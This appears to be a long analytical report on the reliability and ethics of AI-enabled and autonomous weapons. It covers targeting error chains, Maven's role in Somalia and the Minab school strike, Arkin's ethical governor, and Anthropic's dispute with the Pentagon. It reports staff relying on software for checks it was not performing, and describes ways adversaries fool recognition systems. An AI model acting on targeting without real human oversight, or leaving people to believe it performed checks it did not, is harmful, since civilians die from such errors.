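2. Detect: software searches the picture for anything that might be a person or a vehicle. It may miss someone standing in shade, or pick out a scarecrow.
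3. Classify: the software gives each detected object a label, such as "armed man", and a score. The typical error is a wrong label, such as "rifle" for a shovel. A high score means that the picture closely resembles the training examples, which is not the same as a high chance that the label is right.
4. Track: the software follows the labelled person from one frame to the next. If a fighter and a shopkeeper pass behind the same van, the label can jump from one to the other.
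5. Decide: the software compares the label with the rules that people have programmed, such as firing at any armed person on the road after dark. The typical error is a rule that no longer fits, perhaps because residents have returned since someone wrote it.
6. Fire: the gun may miss, or the bullet may pass through the target and hit someone behind. The target may also drop his weapon in the last half second.
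7. Assess: the robot records the result. The typical error is to count a dead civilian as a dead fighter, so nobody learns of the mistake and the next attack repeats it.

Later steps usually don't correct early errors. If the software labels a shopkeeper as a fighter, accurate tracking and shooting make the shopkeeper's death more likely. The success rate of one step, such as the share of shots that hit, is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the whole attack is.

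### Recognising a tank and judging a person

A tank has a distinctive shape, and civilians almost never drive one. Engineers can photograph thousands of tanks from every angle and check that each photo is labeled correctly. Camouflage and darkness still make tanks hard to find, but a good enough picture can show whether an object is a tank.

A picture often doesn't show a person's legal status. Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so what they are doing matters more than how they look. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding sheep. A woman at a window with a phone may be directing artillery or calling her sister. A soldier lying in a ditch may be taking aim, or may be too badly wounded to fight and therefore protected. Better cameras help only a little when a person's status depends on what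 they did ten minutes ago or what a shouted sentence meant.

Training software to tell fighters from civilians, or to recognise surrender, is harder than training it to recognise tanks. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a white cloth, dropping a weapon or just stopping, and there are far fewer recordings of surrender than of tanks. Someone also has to label each recording, and if experts disagree about who in a video was a fighter, engineers have no reliable labels to test the software against.

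Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue for limiting them to attacking tanks or incoming missiles, or to operating on land that every civilian has left, which avoids most judgements about people. That is a good argument for some battlefields, but it doesn't help much with a robot that is supposed to protect people in their own streets, where an attacker may look like everyone else. Newer AI models can interpret a whole scene instead of just drawing boxes around objects. They may recognise a stretcher or a white flag that older software would have missed, but they still can't use facts that no sensor recorded.

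### Why most alarms can be false

Even software with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags as fighters, because civilians usually far outnumber them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a robot's camera has 1,000 people in view, of whom 20 are fighters. The software flags 95 per cent of the fighters, which is 19 people. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Only 28 per cent of the 68 people flagged are fighters. A robot that shot everyone it flagged would shoot more than twice as many civilians as fighters, even though its software classifies 95 per cent of people correctly.

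| Fighters among 1,000 people | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 19 | about 5 | about 80% |
| 2 | 0.5% | about 2 | about 5 | about 28% |

Cutting false alarms by 90 per cent helps greatly, but one flag in five is still wrong. If the same improved software moves to a quieter town with only two fighters per 1,000 people, the share of correct flags falls back to about 28 per cent. The fewer fighters a town has, the less anyone can trust a single flag, which is a problem for machines meant to keep ordinary towns safe.

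Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the software flags anyone, but the robot then misses more fighters. A stricter setting might flag only one civilian but miss ten of the twenty fighters. A second check is often better. If another sensor or a human reviewer cleared 95 per cent of the 49 wrongly flagged civilians, only two or three would remain. The second check has to be independent, though, because a hurried reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen will clear almost nobody.

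### How small error rates add up

Suppose a robot force attacks the wrong target in one of every 1,000 attacks on average, and that each error is independent of the others. Over 10,000 attacks, the expected number of wrongful attacks is ten, and the chance of making no errors is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. For a 99 per cent chance of making no errors over the same number of attacks, the error rate would have to be about one in a million.

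A modern campaign can quickly reach ten thousand attacks. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all of them supported by Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system. People approved those strikes, so this was AI-assisted rather than autonomous targeting.

A low error rate is also hard to prove. Testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, they need about three million. The trials also have to be run in conditions like those where the robots will fight.

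A guarantee that works like a warranty doesn't require perfection, and ten wrongful attacks in 10,000 would be a far lower rate than in most wars. But none of the wartime records comes close to demonstrating an error rate that low in telling fighters from civilians.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most impressive figures for AI-guided weapons come from Ukraine's small attack drones. The CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Once the pilot locks on to a vehicle, onboard guidance software can keep the drone flying towards it even if jamming cuts the link.

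This improvement has a plausible cause, but the figures are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, and crews who get the better equipment may also be better pilots. More importantly, the pilot has usually chosen the target already, so the gain is in tracking and hitting it. A drone with an 80 per cent hit rate would hit an ambulance just as reliably if the pilot had mistaken it for an army truck.

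Software does much worse when it has to find targets by itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These data are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they measure object recognition, which is easier than judging who is a civilian.

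### The Patriot deaths of 2003

An older case is better understood because investigators could examine the equipment and question the crews. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and a Patriot missile killed both crew members. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed the pilot.

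The human role differed between the two shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had not worked, and the battery had poor communications with other units that could have corrected the mistake. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer in the F/A-18 case ordered the launchers made ready but did not order a launch. The battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

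The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained in 2005 why such accidents were likely. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With about 60 batteries in operation, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare false alarm could kill someone. Patriot software has changed since, but the aircraft of 2003 were also easier to identify than civilians in a crowd, because they carried equipment for identifying themselves as friendly.

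### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after record of AI-assisted targeting covers US strikes in Somalia. Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that trained software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. The US military introduced it at a Somali air base in December 2017, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm before and after that date. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published the study with the news site The Intercept in November 2026.

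In the two years before Project Maven, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

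Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven was supposed to help the military find more targets and strike them faster, and software that does this can raise the civilian toll even if it makes no individual strike less accurate.

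The study can't show that Maven caused either part of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have caused the whole increase. People made the decisions to attack throughout. The Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't.

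The record undermines any confident claim that Maven had made strikes safer for Somali civilians. Palantir, which supplies the current Maven system, told the journalists that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that claim would require the same missing information about individual strikes.

Maven's involvement is publicly known in two other places. One is the Syrian village of Barisha, where US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said he and his two dead friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was the human judgement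 about who was inside.

The other case is a set of US strikes in Iraq in 2024. An official at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, said afterwards that the Maven software had helped to identify the targets. Airwars reports that up to three civilians died and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Even here, we can't tell from the software's involvement whether the same people would have died without it.

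### What went wrong at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, according to Egypt Independent. The Associated Press reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) that at least one US missile hit the school. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

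The clearest cause of the Minab school strike is outdated information. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

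Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*.

AI's role in the strike is harder to establish. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same view from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Those interviewed thought the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

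Officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon inquiry later told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems was one failure, alongside the old intelligence, the wrong classification and the lack of time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account, although its headline makes AI sound like the only cause. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff finished target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection specialists from ten to one, and none reviewed the site.

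Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that checks old intelligence for inconsistencies. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

The two accounts are compatible. Analysts had misclassified the school long before the war, and years of slower human review had failed to correct its database entry. Maven didn't create that error, but it helped staff move so quickly that they had less chance to catch it, and some of them relied on the software for a check it wasn't performing. Nobody has shown that the strike depended on AI. Still, an autonomous robot that took its targets from the same database could have attacked the school without any fault in its camera, tracking or aim.

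### Unfamiliar places, tricks and shared faults

Image-recognition software works best on scenes that resemble its training examples. It can fail when the landscape, season or style of clothing is unfamiliar, often without warning, because many programs assign one of their existing labels to whatever they detect. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate at detection in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. More varied training data reduces the problem. Engineers can also program a robot to hold fire when a scene looks unlike its training data, but robots can't reliably recognise such scenes, and an enemy could exploit a robot that often holds fire.

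Enemies will also try to deceive the machines. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers had spent days training a robot to detect marines walking. Eight marines then tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. Current software would probably do better, and one small test proves little about error rates. But the marines quickly found tricks that the engineers had not thought to include in the training.

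Enemies could trick robots into killing civilians or people who are surrendering. Fighters who learn that a robot never shoots at raised hands can approach with their hands up and then attack. If engineers respond by making the robot less willing to accept a surrender, it will kill people who are really surrendering. An attacker who wants to discredit the robots' owner could also try to make civilians look like fighters so that the robots shoot them. Soldiers face false surrenders too, but an enemy who finds a trick that works on one robot can use it on every robot with the same software.

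Identical machines can therefore fail together, which the calculation about 10,000 attacks left out by assuming independent errors. Suppose 1,000 robots each make one decision. If each has its own one-in-1,000 chance of error, on average one robot will shoot the wrong person. If instead there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a faulty software update makes all of them wrong at once, the average number of errors is the same, but usually there will be none, and in rare cases all 1,000 robots will shoot the wrong person. A long clean record would then be much less reassuring, because the robots may not have met the conditions that trigger the fault.

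Shared data can have the same effect as shared software. Lawfare warns that AI can magnify old sources of error as well as create new ones, and a single outdated entry in a target database can mislead every machine and officer that uses it. However, engineers who find a fault can correct it in the whole fleet, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Someone has to notice the fault first, which depends on honest assessment after each attack.

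### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

This technical question became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them without restrictions. Anthropic argued that even the most capable general-purpose models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

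The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In its view, the law and the armed forces should set the limits, not a supplier. It did not challenge the claim about reliability. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the company went to court over the label. Judges can rule on whether the label was lawful without deciding whether a model can tell a fighter from a civilian, so that question remains open.

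Anthropic's judgement deserves some weight, because the company knows its models well and was arguing against a use that a large customer did not want ruled out. But Amodei's statement gave no error rate, and it concerned the models of early 2026, which newer ones have since surpassed. It also concerned general-purpose models like Claude, so the small image-recognition programs that Ukrainian companies fit to gun turrets need separate tests.

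Anthropic did not object to AI-assisted targeting. According to The New York Times, Claude already worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, cites earlier reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Either way, the company's position depends on a person catching the software's mistakes. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for real control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An officer with only minutes to check a long list may catch few of the errors that worried Anthropic.

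## Whether robots could spare civilians that soldiers would harm

Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, and some harm civilians on purpose. A robot that makes mistakes could still save lives if the soldiers it replaced would have killed more civilians. Supporters of armed robots add that using them keeps soldiers alive, and that robots might rescue people whom no government will send soldiers to save.

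### Arkin's argument from restraint

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers harm civilians partly because combat makes them frightened, angry, exhausted and eager for revenge, and training doesn't prevent this reliably.
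2. Engineers can build robots without such emotions.
3. A robot doesn't have to protect itself. When it is unsure about a target it can wait, even if waiting gets it destroyed.
4. Better sensors and software will eventually let robots identify lawful targets at least as well as soldiers can.

Arkin asked only that robots do better than soldiers in comparable circumstances. He did not expect them to behave perfectly, but he thought meeting this standard would mean fewer civilian deaths. He also pointed out that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

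For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relied on a mental-health survey that a US Army team carried out in Iraq in 2006. The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and for the first time asked about the treatment of civilians. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On other questions, the team reported soldiers and marines separately:

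| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That may be true of torture, but a tenth of the respondents reported mistreating civilians or their property. The team counted theft, property damage, hitting and kicking as mistreatment, however, so the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully.

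The survey also found that angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. Arkin's first premise depends on this link, but the correlation does not show that anger caused the mistreatment, since the angriest troops may also have served in the most dangerous places. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues later found, in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour.

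The same study weakens the claim that training can't do much. In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in a US brigade in Iraq discussed film scenes, such as the village raid in *Platoon*, with small groups of their soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes. The share of surveyed soldiers who said they had damaged property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

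The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may only have learned which answers their officers wanted. There is still little quantitative research on whether such training changes behaviour in battle, according to *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog. But if the improvement was even partly real, robots have to outperform well-trained and well-led soldiers rather than the soldiers of 2006, and training soldiers with an hour of film clips costs much less than a robot.

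Some wrongful shootings have little to do with anger. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an approaching enemy, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but that a person should still decide whether to kill. Even without anger, a robot given the same misleading reports might have fired too.

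### The ethical governor

Arkin's team also designed software to make a robot obey the law. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and runs four checks.

1. Is the target certain enough? The software turns sensor data into statements such as "enemy convoy" or "near a hospital". If its certainty about the target is below a threshold that people set for the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better look.
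2. Does anything forbid the attack? The software compares the situation with a list of bans from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One violated ban is enough to stop the attack.
3. Do the robot's orders require it? If they don't, the robot holds its fire even when the attack would be legal.
4. Is the harm to civilians acceptable? The software searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage. If the damage would still be too great for the importance of the target, it cancels the attack.

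A person can also stop the robot with an override, which Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares to a big red button.

The team tested the governor on a simulated aerial drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose where to drop the bomb so that it would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The law of proportionality also accepts some civilian deaths, so this isn't necessarily a malfunction.

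In both scenarios, the drone had correctly identified the enemy before the governor started running. The team openly assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible. Their tests therefore show that programmers can turn some legal rules into working software, but not that a robot would apply them to the right people.

### At a checkpoint and beside a wounded fighter

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at night and doesn't slow down. The driver may have a bomb, or may just have missed the sign. A frightened soldier has a few seconds to decide and a strong reason to shoot. A robot can roll into the road, turn on a light, shout a warning in the local language and wait.

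The difference could be large. Suppose 1,000 cars a year fail to stop and five of them carry bombs. Soldiers who fire at every car would shoot at 995 harmless ones. If robots always waited instead, the army would lose five vehicles, or $100,000 if each costs $20,000. Most armies would accept that price, and this is probably the best example of what Arkin had in mind.

The advantage shrinks when people are near the robot. If families are queuing at the barrier, the bomb will kill them too, so the robot faces much the same choice as the soldier. An army could reduce this problem by posting the robot a few hundred metres further out, where commanders would not want to leave a soldier alone. But a robot that protects people will often have people close by, so the premise that it has nothing to lose by waiting will often be false.

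A soldier clearing a trench who finds a man lying beside a rifle might shoot him for fear of a hidden grenade, or in revenge for a dead friend. A robot can risk the grenade, but it first has to recognise that the man is too badly hurt to fight. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* listed this among the profound technical challenges still to solve. The governor's rule is to treat a wounded man as protected and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. It can apply that rule only if other software correctly reports that he is wounded, and someone still has to come and give him medical care.

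Robots have taken prisoners in Ukraine. Zelensky said robots had captured a position in April 2026, and the 3rd Assault Brigade reported a surrender to robots in July 2025. By the brigade's account, one robot blew up part of a Russian dugout, and when a second approached, the soldiers inside held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. A drone then guided them to Ukrainian lines. The operators could wait for the men to come out because no Ukrainian soldier was standing at the entrance.

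These reports support the premise that people are more patient when only a machine is at risk. They don't show that software can recognise a surrender, because human operators watched the video and accepted the surrenders. The reports also come from one side, which is unlikely to announce cases where soldiers tried to surrender to a robot and died.

### Mercy, refusal and the commander's settings

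A robot without fear or anger also lacks pity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said in 2013 that humans can act "out of compassion or grace" and see when a situation calls for leniency, according to Innovation Toronto's *UN human rights expert calls moratorium lethal autonomous robots*. A soldier who may legally shoot an enemy conscript asleep at his post can still decide to spare him. A robot under Arkin's governor would fire if its orders required it and no ban applied.

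Many soldiers may be reluctant to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin treats these figures, which historians have since questioned, as evidence of how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters. But if many soldiers do hold back, robots that fire whenever the rules allow could kill more people than the soldiers they replace, even while breaking the law less often.

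Soldiers can refuse an order to massacre civilians, although many have obeyed such orders. Arkin's governor is meant to block these orders too, and fear of punishment would not affect it. But whether it blocks an attack depends on settings that people choose. Before each mission, officers set the certainty threshold and rate the target's importance from one to five. The governor allows no civilian damage at a rating of one and a high level of damage at five. An officer who wants more attacks can raise the rating without changing anything else in the software. Two people must approve any change to the permanent rules that come from the laws of war, but this prevents a harmful change only if the second person objects.

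Arkin's supporters can reply that officers also change how cautious soldiers are, as the US government did when it loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia. A software setting at least leaves a record, and a decent commander can use it to make a whole fleet more careful in an afternoon. But a bad commander can reduce the fleet's caution just as quickly, whereas soldiers have to be persuaded or threatened to take less care, and some will desert or talk to journalists.

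Arkin's position was more cautious than many summaries suggest. He supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. He also thought robots would outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, working alongside them in wars between states, and not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. These limits exclude most of the places where people need protection from neighbours, militias or gangs.

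### Sending machines instead of soldiers

A simpler argument, which suits the companies selling armed robots, is that armies have a moral duty to send a robot wherever a soldier might otherwise die. The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a careful version of this argument for remotely piloted aircraft, saying that if a mission is justified, a commander shouldn't make soldiers risk death when a machine could do the job equally well. *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012), a blog post, quotes his conclusion that "other things being equal" using such technology "is, in fact, obligatory".

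1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains that Strawser saw drones as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies. If archers and artillery crews may fight from a distance, it is hard to see why a drone pilot may not. The duty to use drones applies only to the side whose cause is just, and only if the machine is at least as good at sparing civilians as the alternative. First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* quotes Strawser calling drones preferable if they are "more discriminate" than less precise weapons. Strawser also rejected weapons that attack without a person in the loop, so his argument supports teleoperated robots but not autonomous ones.

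Even prominent critics of armed robots accept the use of robots for some tasks. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, estimates that the number of ground robots in Middle East conflicts grew from 150 in 2004 to between 6,000 and 12,000. Soldiers used them mainly for surveillance and against roadside bombs, the most common cause of death among allied troops, and Sharkey grants that they saved many soldiers' lives. Sparrow (2010), in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, finds it hard to see anything wrong with using robots to neutralise bombs or clear minefields. Mine clearance also protects farmers and children for years after a war. The Ukrainian robots that evacuate the wounded do similar lifesaving work. None of these tasks requires a gun, so the robots' success is poor evidence for arming them.

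Using robots to fight may shift some of the danger from soldiers to civilians. The philosopher Leveringhaus recalls Michael Ignatieff's remark that NATO did most of the fighting in the 1999 Kosovo War while the Serbs did most of the dying. An enemy who can't reach soldiers may attack their families, the factories that build the robots, or the town where the operators work. A distant operator also knows less about a street than a soldier who has patrolled it for months. An army that refuses to risk its own people may fire from further away, or stay in its base when villagers need help.

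Robots could also reduce the danger to civilians. A commander whose platoon is trapped by enemy fighters may call in an air strike on the surrounding houses to save it, but could abandon six trapped robots. It is uncertain whether armies would use fewer air strikes, because the same commander could order more ambitious attacks with fewer soldiers at risk. Whether Strawser's condition of "other things being equal" holds depends on the answer. A robot that saves five soldiers but leads to ten more civilian deaths does not improve human security, which includes the safety of both groups.

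### Robots as rescuers

Armed robots are most attractive as a way to stop a massacre when nobody will send soldiers. The draft paper *Defensive Autonomous Weapon Systems, Humanitarian Intervention, and the Golem of Prague* takes as its model the Golem, a man of clay from Jewish folklore. In a 1909 version of the legend, a rabbi makes the Golem to guard the Jews of Prague. The Golem fights only when attacked, never kills anyone, and hands attackers to the authorities. The rabbi turns him back into clay once the danger has passed.

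The paper describes hypothetical robots that behave in much the same way. They stay within a set area, accept new orders, can't be hacked, identify attackers reliably and follow international law. A robot under fire when no people are in danger should take cover. It may use deadly force to protect itself only if losing it would leave people exposed. If the people it protects later launch a war of revenge, it stops helping them attack.

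The paper treats these as assumptions and leaves aside whether anyone could build such a robot or verify that it met the conditions. Its political argument is that governments would be readier to help if robots took the risk, because they would lose fewer soldiers and probably spend less money. Robots would not commit rape or start a black market, and their owners could recall them afterwards, whereas rifles given to a local militia are hard to take back. Robots could also make it easier to start rescues for the same reason critics worry that they make it easier to start wars.

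Rwanda is the paper's main example. From April to July 1994, extremists led the killing of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi. The Clinton administration did not intervene, partly because it feared a repeat of the political backlash over the American soldiers killed in Somalia in 1993. In Kigali, Belgian peacekeepers guarded a school where some 2,000 people had taken shelter. Belgium withdrew the peacekeepers soon after ten of its soldiers were killed, and militiamen then killed most of the people inside. Robots might have helped at that school because it had a boundary to defend, the attackers were coming from outside, and the guards left partly for fear of more casualties.

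Most of the killing was harder to stop. In villages across a hilly country, neighbours killed neighbours with machetes, which farmers also carried every day. Killers and victims mostly spoke the same language and looked alike, so a robot would have needed to identify who was hunting whom.

Fear of casualties was only part of the problem. American officials considered jamming the radio station that was inciting the killers, which would have put few American lives at risk. The Pentagon advised against it, citing the cost, legal objections and doubts that it would work. A government that turned down jamming might well have found reasons not to send robots. Robots would probably make rescue more likely where leaders want to act but fear losses, and make little difference where leaders don't care enough or a major power protects the killers. The Golem paper expresses doubt that robots could prevent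 abuses when sending them would violate a military superpower's sovereignty.

Even willing rescuers need much more than firepower to protect people:

- permission from the local government or a mandate from an international body, and a plan for when the robots will leave;
- people who can talk to residents, learn who is in danger and notice when a rumour is about to start a riot;
- food, water, medicine and safe routes, because a well-guarded camp can still starve;
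- police, judges and jails for captured attackers, since even the Golem had authorities to hand them to;
- mechanics, batteries and communications links, in a place where the power may have failed.

Armed robots could take over the most dangerous peacekeeping work, such as guarding a gate, while people did the rest. Those people would still be exposed to attack, so governments could not eliminate the risk of casualties. A mission that begins as a rescue can also take on another purpose. The paper calls the 2011 intervention in Libya a success that restored stability, but foreign air power helped overthrow the government, and Libya fell into another civil war within a few years.

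### Müller's defence

The philosopher Müller (2016) combined several of these arguments in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*. He argued that autonomous weapons would make war less bad because robots don't rape, feel anger or fear, or commit war crimes unless someone programs them to. He added that they can "fire second" and that the data they record would help catch war criminals. He expected fewer deaths among both soldiers and civilians.

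Müller gave no estimate of how many lives this would save. He also acknowledged that robots have limited judgement and common sense, will sometimes carry out unlawful orders, and make it easier to order a killing. He conceded that they make wars more likely in the short run, which matters for his conclusion. If robots made the average war 20 per cent less deadly, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than 25 per cent more frequent.

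Müller also conceded in 2016 that if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain, the consequences "would certainly be bad". He expected the first owners to be the United States, China and Russia. This concession matters more now that Ukraine has cheap ground vehicles and targeting modules, because the parts for an autonomous weapon are no longer limited to a few rich states. By Müller's own reasoning, killer robots are probably less good news than they seemed when he wrote.

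### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In his 2013 UN report, Heyns argued that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings", as the campaign group UNA-UK quotes it. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he told the UN Human Rights Council that killing a person deserves at least some deliberation and that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter". Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, treats this objection as separate from whether machines can follow the law. On this view, a person whom software selects to die is wronged even if a careful soldier would have made the same choice, because nobody considered that person's life before ending it.

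Suppose soldiers in some war would wrongly kill 100 civilians and autonomous robots would wrongly kill 60. An obvious reply to Heyns is that the 40 people spared by using robots have dignity too, and most of them would presumably prefer to live. Soldiers don't always deliberate before they kill either. An artillery crew never sees the people its shells kill, and a soldier in a rage may not think at all. Anyone who accepts artillery therefore needs to explain why robots are worse.

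One could answer that the artillery crew chose to fire at that place and time, while the officer who sent out the robot may not have known whom it would shoot. But this is a difference of degree, since an officer who sends a robot against tanks in an empty desert knows more about the likely victims than a crew shelling a town at night. The objection also doesn't apply to a robot whose operator considers each shot, or to one that only carries the wounded.

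This objection seems a weak reason to let 40 more people die, if that were the choice, but no record yet shows that robots would save those lives. The objection is stronger outside war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as in armed conflict. An armed robot patrolling a peaceful town would assess thousands of residents a day as possible threats. Nearly all of them would be harmless, but they would have to live with being assessed this way even if the robot never fired.

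## Whether states use force more readily when no soldier is at risk

Even if robots harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do in every battle, they could still increase total deaths by making governments more willing to start battles. Müller, who thinks killer robots are probably good news, conceded that they make wars more likely in the short run. Nobody has a record of how armed ground robots affect decisions to go to war, so the evidence comes from theory, surveys, wargames and incidents involving aerial drones.

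### The price of starting a fight

A government considering an attack weighs the expected gains against the expected losses. Suppose its leaders think that destroying a neighbour's missile site is worth the lives of up to five of their soldiers. They would call off a raid in which they expected to lose twelve, but would go ahead if robots could carry out most of it and reduce the expected loss to one.

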